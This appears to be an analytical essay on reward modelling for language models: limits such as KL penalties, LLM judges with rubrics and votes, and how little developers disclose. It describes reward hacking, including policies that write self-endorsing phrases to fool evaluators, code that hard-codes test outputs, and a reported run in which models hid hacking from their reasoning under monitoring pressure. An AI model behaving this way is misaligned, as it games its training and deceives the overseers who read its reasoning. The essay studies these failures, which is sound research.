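DeepSeek-R1's separate helpfulness and safety reward models scored responses only in the last 400 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage. If that stage kept the earlier batch size of 512, those steps covered about 205,000 responses, as many as Llama 2-Chat's longest PPO runs. However, some of DeepSeek-R1's responses would have been answers to reasoning problems.

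*DeepSeek-R1* supports the limit with a single graph, which shows the reward rising during training against the helpfulness model while performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek interprets this as reward hacking caused by biases or inaccuracies in the reward model.

The graph is good evidence that long training against this reward model did damage, but it does not show that 400 steps was the right limit, because it does not compare different limits. Falling programming performance is also an indirect sign of reward hacking, since a policy might lose some programming skill even with a perfect helpfulness reward if training concentrated on general conversation. A more direct test of whether the answers were getting worse would have been to ask people to compare answers from different points in the run.

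### Clipping

A developer could also cap the reward. With a cap of 3, a response that the reward model scores at 12 earns no more than one it scores at 3, so an extreme error loses much of its influence. The cap also removes real differences in quality between responses that score above it.

The clipping settings in the Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 reports apply to the policy's probabilities, not to the reward. They limit how much training can gain from changing those probabilities in one update. With Llama 2's threshold of 0.2, training stops encouraging an output once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. With DeepSeek-R1's ratio of 10, training stops encouraging an output only once it is 11 times as likely. The reward formulas in the two reports contain no cap.

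GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which indirectly limits the effect of extreme rewards. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9, however inflated the score. But the division also magnifies trivial differences. If fifteen responses score 1.00 and one scores 1.01, the higher-scoring response also gets an advantage of about 3.9.

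### Replacing learned rewards with checks

Developers can avoid a learned reward altogether when answers can be checked. DeepSeek used no neural reward models in R1's reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Instead, it compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran programs against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that neural reward models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes substantial compute and complicates the training process.

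DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version that used only rule-based rewards, for 10,400 steps, 26 times as many as it allowed for the learned rewards in R1. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek still used some learned judgment for reasoning when it selected examples for a later round of supervised fine-tuning, because it had its V3 language model compare some answers with reference solutions.

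DeepSeek's recent work continues in this direction. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. It attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to larger, more diverse and more verifiable sets of automatically generated tasks and environments. This does not show that the company has stopped using learned rewards for qualities such as tone. Google's reports on Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 list verifiable rewards alongside learned or model-based ones.

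Checks can be wrong too. If a unit test tries only three inputs, a program that stores the three expected outputs will pass. A developer who notices this can read the test and add more inputs, but a reward model's errors are spread across its parameters and are much harder to find.

### One limit for good and bad scores

A KL penalty applies the same β to every prompt and response, so it restrains the policy equally where the reward is right and where it is wrong. Suppose two responses each score 2 points above an average one, but only one deserves to. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the likelihood of each, relative to the average response, by about 7.4. Raising β to 2 reduces this factor to about 2.7 for both, so they remain equally favoured. A pessimistic reward could separate them. If it took 1.5 points off the undeserved score, that response's factor at β = 1 would fall to about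 1.6.

A single stopping point has the same weakness. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that they had overoptimised an early policy for harmlessness while probably underoptimising it for helpfulness. Many of their policies at that stage told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Stopping sooner would have reduced this problem but made the policy less helpful, so the team trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts instead. Setting a separate KL penalty for each domain, which DeepSeek found was needed, is another partial remedy, but each penalty still applies equally to reliable and unreliable scores within its domain.

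Limiting the distance also does not control which errors the policy exploits within that limit. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO with a KL penalty weight of 0.02 and a length penalty. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The KL penalty, which applied in every run, did not prevent the rise in confidence or the drop in accuracy.

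The main advantage of uniform limits is that they don't require several reward models or a calibrated estimate of error. A KL penalty needs only the probabilities that the policy and its reference model assign to each response, and early stopping needs only a periodic evaluation. Uniform limits can also restrain errors that uncertainty estimates miss. A penalty for disagreement barely lowered the score of answer C, the neat list that all five reward models overrated, but a KL penalty would still have slowed the policy's shift towards such lists. Distance from the reference model is also a reasonable, if crude, warning sign, because reward models tend to be less reliable on responses unlike those they were trained on.

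Choosing the limit still requires evidence from outside the reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proves that, for best-of-n and some related methods, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases, under certain assumptions. This makes the best setting easier to search for, but the paper's search procedure needs true scores as well as proxy scores. A developer therefore needs enough trusted judgments to locate one peak, probably far fewer than it would take to calibrate an error estimate for every kind of response.

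## Language-model judges, repeated votes and rubrics

Several developers now get rewards for open-ended tasks from a language-model judge, which grades responses in words or scores. Researchers also call it a generative reward model because it generates text. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same number every time, without explanation. A developer can give a judge written criteria, read the reasons for its grades and have it grade the same response again. Repeated grades often differ, so the developer can measure their spread without a second model.

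### How a judge produces a reward

The developer gives the judge a prompt containing the task, the response and the criteria. The judge writes a critique followed by a score or verdict, and a program extracts the score. The policy then trains on that score like any other reward.

The criteria often form a rubric, a list of separate points to check. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) specify 7 to 20 items per question, each with a weight. Essential items, such as critical facts or safety checks, have a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, and optional ones 1 or 2. Common mistakes, called pitfalls, have a weight of −1 or −2. For one medical question, an essential item is identifying a non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive test for ureteric stones.

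Suppose the rubric also has an important item with a weight of 3, an optional one with a weight of 1 and a pitfall with a weight of −2. A response that satisfies the essential and important items but falls into the pitfall earns 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 points. Dividing by the maximum of 9 gives a reward of 0.67.

A judge can easily grade negative items the wrong way round, so the judge's prompt in *MetaRubric* (2026) defines "met" as the described behaviour being present, even when that behaviour is undesirable. It also requires specific evidence for every verdict and instructs the judge to grade substantive correctness rather than tone, headings or topical overlap. Without this last instruction, a policy might earn points by mentioning every topic in the rubric while getting the facts wrong.

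Small models can be suitable judges for narrow rubric questions. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. The verdicts are weighted according to the rubric and combined into a reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy. The paper compares this method with a version that replaces the written verdicts with a calibrated linear classifier on a frozen judge model. A rubric makes the reward easier to inspect, but a quality missing from the rubric does not count toward the reward, even if users value it.

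### Grading the same response several times

In a made-up example, a judge grades two answers five times each on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Answer | Grades | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 7, 7, 8, 7, 7 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| E | 10, 4, 9, 5, 9 | 7.4 | 2.4 |

A single grade for answer E could be anything from 4 to 10, but the average of several grades varies much less. If the grades are independent, the random error in the average of k grades is roughly the standard deviation divided by √k, which is about 1.1 for answer E. E's mean is only 0.2 higher than D's, so these votes are very weak evidence that E is better. Training on the mean still favours E, while training on the mean minus the standard deviation favours D, by 6.8 to 5.0.

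The spread of a judge's repeated grades measures how consistent the judge is, not how accurate it is. Grades may vary because the judge cannot determine whether a claim is true, or because one critique emphasises brevity and the next emphasises detail. The second kind of variation resembles a difference in taste between people, and penalising it would discourage answers that are merely unusual.

Repeated votes also share the judge's fixed biases. Suppose a judge overrates neatly formatted answers by 2 points and its grades have a random error of 1 point. The typical error of one grade is √(2² + 1²), or 2.24. Averaging 32 grades reduces it to 2.01, only 10% less. The spread among the grades measures only the random error, not the larger bias.

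In GRPO, averaging several votes also makes tied rewards less common. If a judge gives every response in a group an 8, the group provides no training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often this happens and what share of response pairs have tied rewards. A group graded 8, 8, 8 and 7 still provides some signal, even though half its pairs tie. The differences that averaging introduces may be due to chance, however, and GRPO magnifies even tiny ones.

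### DeepSeek's judge and its vote filter

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, tested repeated judging in detail in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. They built a judge called DeepSeek-GRM. Given a prompt and one or more responses, it writes its own principles for judging that case, writes a critique based on them and gives each response a whole-number grade from 1 to 10.

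An early experiment showed that the quality of the principles matters. On a difficult part of RewardBench, GPT-4o picked the better response 76.1% of the time without principles, 75.9% with principles it had written itself, and 77.8% with principles that had already led to correct grades. Selecting those last principles required knowing the right answers, so the team trained the judge to write better ones.

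Liu and colleagues trained the judge in two stages. In the first, they sampled judgments on responses with known preference labels and fine-tuned the judge on a selection of them, discarding judgments that contradicted the labels and cases so easy that every attempt was correct. In the second, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the judge gave its highest grade to the best response and −1 otherwise. For single responses, the judge had to match the known grade.

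The team sampled the judge up to 32 times for each set of responses and added up each response's grades. They shuffled the responses before each sample so that their order would not bias the total. With 32 votes, a total can range from 32 to 320, which allows finer distinctions than a single grade from 1 to 10.

Some votes rest on poor principles or faulty critiques, so the team also trained a "meta" reward model to predict whether each judgment was correct. Only the half of the votes with the highest predictions counted towards the total. The 27-billion-parameter judge had the following average scores across four reward-model tests:

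| Votes | All votes counted | Best half counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the first eight votes, as one would expect if most votes share the remaining errors. Comparing against the single-vote score also overstates the value of voting, because that score comes from sampling with some randomness. The same judge scored 69.9 in one pass when it always chose the most probable next word. Compared with that, 32 votes add 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the filter. Writing principles before grading added 2.4 points in a single pass.

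Consistent scores did not guarantee accuracy. The team also tested a model that writes a critique and then outputs a scalar score. Its scores barely changed across samples even when its critiques changed a lot, so eight votes raised its result only from 68.5 to 68.8. A developer who took its small spread to mean it was reliable would have trusted it more than DeepSeek-GRM, whose result with eight votes was higher, at 70.6.

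The filter uses an estimate of reliability only to choose among votes. It always keeps half of them, even if all are poor, and the resulting total has no uncertainty interval. A policy trained on these totals would not receive a lower reward when every judgment of its response was doubtful.

Voting can partly make up for a smaller model. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge were about as accurate as one pass by a 671-billion-parameter judge that the team had trained. However, the judge must write a new set of principles and a new critique for each vote. A run of 205,000 responses, the length of Llama 2-Chat's longest PPO runs, would need about 1.6 million judgments if the judge graded each response separately and voted eight times on each.

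On one of the tests, which covers checkable answers, an ordinary scalar reward model outscored DeepSeek-GRM with 32 filtered votes, 66.7 to 63.2. All these tests use fixed responses, and no policy was trained against the judge. Liu and colleagues list using the judge in online reinforcement learning as a future direction, so the paper is not evidence of its use in a released model.

### Several judges, one shared mistake

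*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, in which averaging four evaluators failed to prevent reward hacking, tested judges under long policy training. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, at first served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy on GSM8K math problems rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the known answers.

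Accuracy fell sharply when training continued far beyond that point, although the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to repeat its final answer excessively or write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The paper attributes the success of these phrases to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with any statement presented.

Adding three fixed evaluators smoothed the reward but led to the same collapse. The rule for combining them was already somewhat cautious, because averaging logarithms gives extra weight to an evaluator that assigns a very low probability. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.9 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the plain average is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to only 0.29. This did not prevent the collapse because most of the evaluators gave high scores to the same faulty patterns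 of reasoning.

Training reinforces a mistake more strongly when the evaluators share it. Suppose a phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.2 to 0.9 for one of the four evaluators and doesn't change it for the other three. The average reward rises by about 0.38. If the phrase has the same effect on all four, the average reward rises by 1.50, four times as much. The paper compares this to polling a group of people, which reduces noise but cannot fully remove a bias they share.

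Varied judges have helped in other tests. Voting improved DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy, and each vote could rest on different principles. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, removing a cluster of similar judges corrected nearly half of a panel's mistakes on RewardBench. Afrin and Shihab's five evaluators together chose correct answers more often than the average evaluator did alone. But these tests involved fixed responses or a choice among 32 candidates, where variety can cancel many errors. A long training run gives a model far more chances to find responses that mislead every judge.

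Giving the evaluator known answers protected against the collapse better than adding judges did. When the evaluator saw the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This works only where some answers can be checked. The experiment used one kind of task throughout, so it did not test how well a few checked mathematics problems would keep a judge of humour or tone accurate.

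### Judges in reports on released models

DeepSeek's recent models use a generative reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that, for tasks that are hard to verify, "we dispense with these conventional scalar-based reward models". The team instead wrote rubric-guided training data and had the policy act as the judge, using reinforcement learning to improve both its grading and its answers. According to the report, this brings the model's reasoning ability into the grading, makes scores highly robust and requires few human annotations.

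This is the strongest grade of evidence for rubric-guided judging at DeepSeek, but it does not cover the voting scheme. The account of V4's generative reward model mentions neither repeated votes nor a filter for them, and it includes no measurement of the claimed robustness. A policy that grades itself may accept a false statement for the same reason it wrote it. In the GSM8K study, an evaluator that changed along with the policy gave nearly the same accuracy as a frozen copy, but both came from the same model and could share such errors.

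*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes using K2 as its own critic for subjective tasks. The critic compares the policy's responses in pairs and ranks them using several kinds of rubrics. The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, conversational engagement, and an objective tone without flattery. Human annotators wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

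Moonshot added "prescriptive" rubrics to eliminate reward hacking. One forbids opening with praise for the user or the question. Another targets any sentence explaining why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request, much like the self-endorsement that misled the evaluators on GSM8K. These rules block hacks the developer has already identified, so they are a form of conservative reward use.

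The K2 team also kept updating the critic during training with results from tasks that have verifiable rewards, with the stated aim of grounding subjective judgments in objective results. The GSM8K experiment gives some support to this idea, though K2's critic had to apply what it learned from checkable tasks to creative writing and open-ended questions.

The K2 report warns that its rubrics may share a bias towards confident answers, even when a question is ambiguous. The clarity rubric rewards a single, well-defined answer when the user expects the model to choose, and the prescriptive rules discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong". A response that hedges for good reason can lose on both. The report suggests that future rubrics handle calibrated uncertainty in more detail.

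Moonshot extended this approach in *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), using generative reward models (GRMs) for coding and search agents as well as chat, on top of verified rewards. To limit reward hacking and overfitting to one preference signal, it used "multiple alternative GRM rubrics tailored to different task contexts". This could mean that several rubrics apply to the same response, or that each type of task has its own rubric, in which case no other rubric would offset its errors. The report doesn't give the number of rubrics or a rule for combining them, and it doesn't establish how Moonshot trained the much larger *Kimi K3* (2026), which followed in July.

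The descriptions of rewards for DeepSeek-V4 and the two Kimi models do not mention using the spread between repeated grades. A developer could use that spread to check whether grades differ more between responses than they do when the judge regrades a single response. If four responses had average grades of 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1, and regrading typically moved an average by 0.3, their ranking would be mostly chance. Dropping such groups from training, or giving them less weight, would make the method uncertainty-aware in the strict sense.

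*Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting open-weight models to specialist fields, describes a panel of five judges that grades a model's ideological leanings on contested geopolitical topics by majority vote. The grades are part of an evaluation and are not used as a training reward. When a judge selects preference pairs from candidate answers, it can consult the expert-written document behind each question, which helps it reject fluent but subtly wrong answers that five judges without the document might all accept.

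## What developers of closed models disclose

The flagship Gemini, GPT, Claude and Grok models are closed. People can use them through an app or a programming interface but cannot inspect them, so outsiders depend on what the developers publish. Technical reports describe how a team built a model, while model cards and system cards focus on its uses, limitations and safety tests. DeepSeek and Moonshot, by contrast, publish long training reports and release their models' parameters for anyone to download.

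A developer could answer most questions about a model's learned reward by disclosing how many reward models it used, how large they were, how it combined their scores, whether it estimated the uncertainty of any score, and how it checked the scores against human judgments. Meta's Llama 2 report gives the number of reward models, the rule for combining their scores, and their accuracy on held-out comparisons. Recent model cards for Gemini and Grok describe the reward in a phrase or not at all.

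### Gemini's documents from 2024 to 2026

Google's first Gemma report (2024) compares Gemma's Bradley–Terry reward model with Gemini's. This implies that Gemini had at least one reward model of this kind, but it doesn't rule out others.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke commitments it had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google called the claim "inaccurate". It then published a six-page card, and Fortune reported that at least one AI governance expert found the card's information on safety evaluations "meager". In an updated version, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised to publish a detailed technical report once for each model family. The dispute was about safety testing, so a card that satisfied the critics might still have omitted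 reward modeling.

The promised report, *Gemini 2.5*, covers post-training in two paragraphs. It lists the stages as supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, and says the team used the model itself to help with quality control. Google also gave reinforcement learning more compute and focused on "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards". The latter are most likely language-model judges like those DeepSeek and Moonshot use.

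Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Google credits the improvement to a combination of better data, more compute, changes to the algorithm and wider capabilities, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

The report is much more exact about hardware faults. Google replayed about 0.25% of training steps because it suspected that a chip had silently corrupted the data, and 6% of those replays confirmed a fault, or roughly one confirmed fault in 6,700 steps. The post-training section has no comparable figure for how often a reward model misjudged a response, although such errors also corrupt training.

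Two later model cards use new terms for the training without explaining them. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* refers to "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that can use data on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the model's safety mitigations and human-preference data among its training data.

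The word "critic" is ambiguous. In PPO and some other algorithms, a critic is a network that predicts the policy's future reward. Because Google pairs the critic with human feedback, it more likely means a model that grades responses, which could be one prompted judge, a panel of judges or a reward model trained on another model's labels. Google also lists the phrase alongside dataset filtering and product-level safety filters, so it may describe only the safety part of training.

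The Gemini 3 Pro card acknowledges errors in automated grading, but only in evaluation. Google's automated tests found regressions from Gemini 2.5 Pro on some safety measures. When its staff reviewed the flagged responses by hand, they found the regressions were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. The card does not state whether any of these graders also supplied rewards during training.

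Later model cards in Google DeepMind's Flash series refer readers to earlier cards for information on training data. The references run from *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) through *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* and the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* to the Gemini 3 Pro card, which is ten months older than the September 2026 model.

The Gemini 3 Pro card cannot describe everything in Gemini 3.8 Flash's training, because the newer model has knowledge of some domains up to March 2026, four months after Google published the card. Google also credits Gemini 3.7 Flash with "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation", which may or may not have involved new rewards.

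Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has more than 90 pages, but its section on model training takes up no more than two. Most of the rest covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the risk of losing control of the model.

### A measurement of reward hacking

The Gemini 4 report also contains a direct measurement of reward hacking, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the reasoning the model wrote before answering. During the run, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning.

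The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks rose in line with the associated features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

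This is useful evidence of a danger in judging a model's reasoning. A developer who searches the reasoning for signs of reward hacking could conclude that the problem is shrinking when it is growing. But the quoted passage does not describe the reward the model was exploiting, so it doesn't show whether Google combines several reward models or estimates their errors.

### Whether Google discloses more or less

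Google now publishes many more documents about Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page has 28 Gemini entries, 16 of them dated 2026. But the number of documents is a poor guide to how detailed they are, since five cards in the Flash series refer back to the same description of the training data.

Whether Google's disclosure has increased or decreased depends on which documents one compares. Google said the Gemini 3 Pro card had more essential information than its predecessors, and the card's mention of critic feedback is more specific than the Deep Think card's "novel" techniques. But the Gemini 3 Pro card says less about the reward than the Gemini 2.5 technical report does. The card lists a method among other mitigations, while the report names a reward-modelling stage and two types of reward. The 3.8 Flash card omits even the method. Part of this decline reflects the difference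 between a technical report and a card, so it does not show that Google adopted a stricter secrecy policy.

Disclosure also declined in the open-weight Gemma family, where the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* replaced Gemma 3's list of rewards with a reference to a "similar" approach.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is about as brief as Google's cards. Its account of model development ends with supervised fine-tuning and "reinforcement learning on human and synthetic reward signals". "Synthetic" could cover a language-model judge, a reward model trained on artificial labels or an automatic check of an answer.

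The table compares how these documents describe the reward:

| Passage or document | Description of the reward | Number of reward models | Size | Combination rule | Uncertainty | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemini 2.5*, post-training section | "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro card | "human and critic feedback" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
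| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.8 Flash card | None | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, model development section | "human and synthetic reward signals" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI has disclosed more about particular parts of the reward for its GPT models. Its papers on rule-based rewards and safe-completions give formulas for combining helpfulness with safety, and its account of the GPT-4o update confirms that it used several reward signals but does not give their weights. Each document covers a component or an incident, so readers cannot reconstruct the full reward for any one model from them. Anthropic's detailed papers on preference models and AI-generated labels date from 2022 and concern research models, so they do not establish how the company trains current Claude models.

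### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on the information they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.

Changes to the index may explain part of that fall. The 2025 edition added indicators on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Its scoring may also have become stricter. According to an unofficial summary, AI Cat News' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a company could once earn credit for a vague description of what its model does but must now list the capabilities it specifically optimised during post-training.

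Rankings within a fixed group are less sensitive to such changes. Stanford CRFM's website for its *Foundation Model Transparency Index* compares the six companies scored in all three editions. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta fell from first to fifth and OpenAI from second to sixth, while AI21 Labs rose from fourth to first and Anthropic from fifth to second.

Meta's decline in transparency extends to its reward models. Anyone could download both Llama 2 and Llama 4, but Meta fully described the rewards only for Llama 2, in a detailed 2023 report. *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

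The overall scores don't measure openness about rewards specifically, because the index covers fifteen major areas by Stanford HAI's count, including model access and monitoring after release. Stanford HAI says the whole industry is most opaque about training data, training compute, how models are used and how they affect society. Anthropic's second place reflects its combined performance across many topics, and a developer could reach the same total whether or not it described its reward models.

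Two indicators come close to addressing reward modeling. One covers the capabilities optimised in post-training, which a company could list as "coding, mathematics and tool use" without mentioning how it rewarded them. The other covers the sources of training data, and its wording, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, uses RLHF as an example. A developer that collects people's preferences between model-written answers should report using both human annotation and model-generated data.

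A developer could give that answer truthfully after fitting one reward model, averaging ten, or using the preference pairs directly in DPO with no separate reward model. The index also measures only what companies publish, so a zero does not mean that a company neglects the subject. Google and OpenAI both scored zero on every indicator about basic model information, yet they certainly know their own models' inputs, outputs and size.

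### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers the training process, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. Regulators can ask to see this documentation, but developers don't have to publish it. The public receives only a summary of the content used for training.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to demonstrate compliance, includes a form for the documentation they give regulators. One question on the form, about what the model is designed to optimise for, relates to the reward. But a developer could answer "helpfulness and safety" without explaining how it measures either one, and outsiders cannot check how much detail regulators receive.

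The public summaries contain little about post-training. In a July 2026 summary, Google (2026) describes Gemini's post-training dataset in one general sentence, which lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. Google uses the same sentence for Gemma 4, a family of small models that anyone can download. Readers therefore cannot tell from it whether the closed flagship differs from Gemma 4 in its post-training data or reward models.

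According to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, California also requires developers to post summaries of their datasets on their own websites under its Training Data Transparency Act, which took effect in January 2026. The summaries must include the sources and types of data and whether they contain copyrighted material. A summary might mention preference pairs, because they are data. The reward model fitted to those pairs and the formula that turns its scores into a reward are not datasets, so a summary could show that a developer bought human comparisons without explaining how it used them.

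In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, Partnership on AI sees a wider trend towards private disclosure in voluntary commitments and recent laws. It argues that private disclosure cannot produce the trust and accountability that come from public information. Private disclosure is still useful because a regulator can demand details that a company would never give its rivals, but it does not help a researcher decide whether an experiment resembles current practice.

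### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

Competition is the simplest explanation for why developers disclose so little. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models when it withheld details of GPT-4's data, compute and training method from its 2023 technical report. AlgeriaTech likewise attributes less detailed safety documents partly to commercial pressure, which it believes has weakened the research habits that once produced detailed model cards.

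For reward modeling, the strength of this argument depends on what a developer would reveal. Meta's rule for combining two scores fits on a few lines, but a rival that learned it would still need the comparison data. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons took far more money and labour to produce than the rule did. But even a short statement that a method worked at full scale could save a competitor months of failed experiments. A developer that had spent heavily on finding out whether ensembles help might reasonably want to keep the result secret.

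Developers may also fear that people would exploit the reward. Someone who knew that a safety model overlooked a certain kind of dangerous answer could look for prompts that produce it, since training would not have discouraged it. Google lists vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, as one of the main risks of Gemini 3 Pro. If a company announced how heavily it weighted users' thumbs-up votes, an organised group would also know how much influence it could gain by voting together.

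Disclosing the exact wording of a judge's rubric or a list of the judge's known blind spots could help an attacker, but disclosing the number of reward models or their average accuracy would help very little. Meta published the precision and recall of its safety threshold, and Moonshot published rules against particular reward hacks, so both companies judged fairly specific details safe to share. But both released open-weight models, which attackers could already study directly. Sharing the same details may be riskier for a company that keeps its weights private.

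Disclosure is most valuable when it affects how readers should interpret results that developers already publish. Google reported a 10.4-point improvement for Gemini 3 Pro over Gemini 2.5 Pro on its automated test of text safety. This is fairly good evidence of safer behaviour if the test used a grader unlike any in training, but if the same grader also supplied the reward, part of the improvement could come from answers that exploit its errors. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this effect when an outside judge detected reward hacking that their first evaluator had missed. A sentence stating whether the training and evaluation graders overlap would let readers interpret Google's figure.

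Disclosure also lets other developers learn from mistakes. OpenAI published accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the "goblin" responses, for example, but only after finding unwanted effects in released models. Routine disclosure might let outsiders raise concerns earlier, if it included enough detail for them to recognise the problem.

Publishing the five facts in the table would also let researchers choose a more realistic baseline. Much of the work on ensembles compares them with a single reward model trained on the same pairs. If developers now rely mainly on judges with rubrics, researchers may be improving on a baseline that few flagship models use. A developer could state the five facts in about two sentences without revealing any training data.

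### How much silence can reveal

Silence about a method is weak evidence about its use, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability p that a developer uses ensembles, and a developer that uses them would mention them in a given document with probability m. If the document does not mention them, the probability becomes

P(use | silence) = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + 1 − p]

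An analyst might start with a 30% probability that a developer used uncertainty-aware reward modeling. If a thorough report would have an 80% chance of mentioning the method when it was used, finding no mention lowers that probability to about 8%. If a brief card would have only a 5% chance of mentioning it, finding no mention lowers the probability only to 29%. The Gemini 3 Pro card is close to the second case, because it refers to reinforcement learning from feedback in a single phrase. The Llama 2 report is closer to the first, because Meta described its reward models at length and had an obvious place to mention an ensemble.

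A method's absence from a model card does not necessarily mean that the company is hiding it because it works. Companies also leave out routine steps, abandoned experiments and anything that does not fit the card's format. A KL penalty, for example, is so common that its absence from a short document would not suggest that the developer had dropped it or found a secret improvement.

Vague descriptions have the same limitation. The phrase "human and critic feedback" fits plain RLHF just as well as it fits a system that lowers the reward whenever its graders disagree, so it is not evidence that Google uses one rather than the other.
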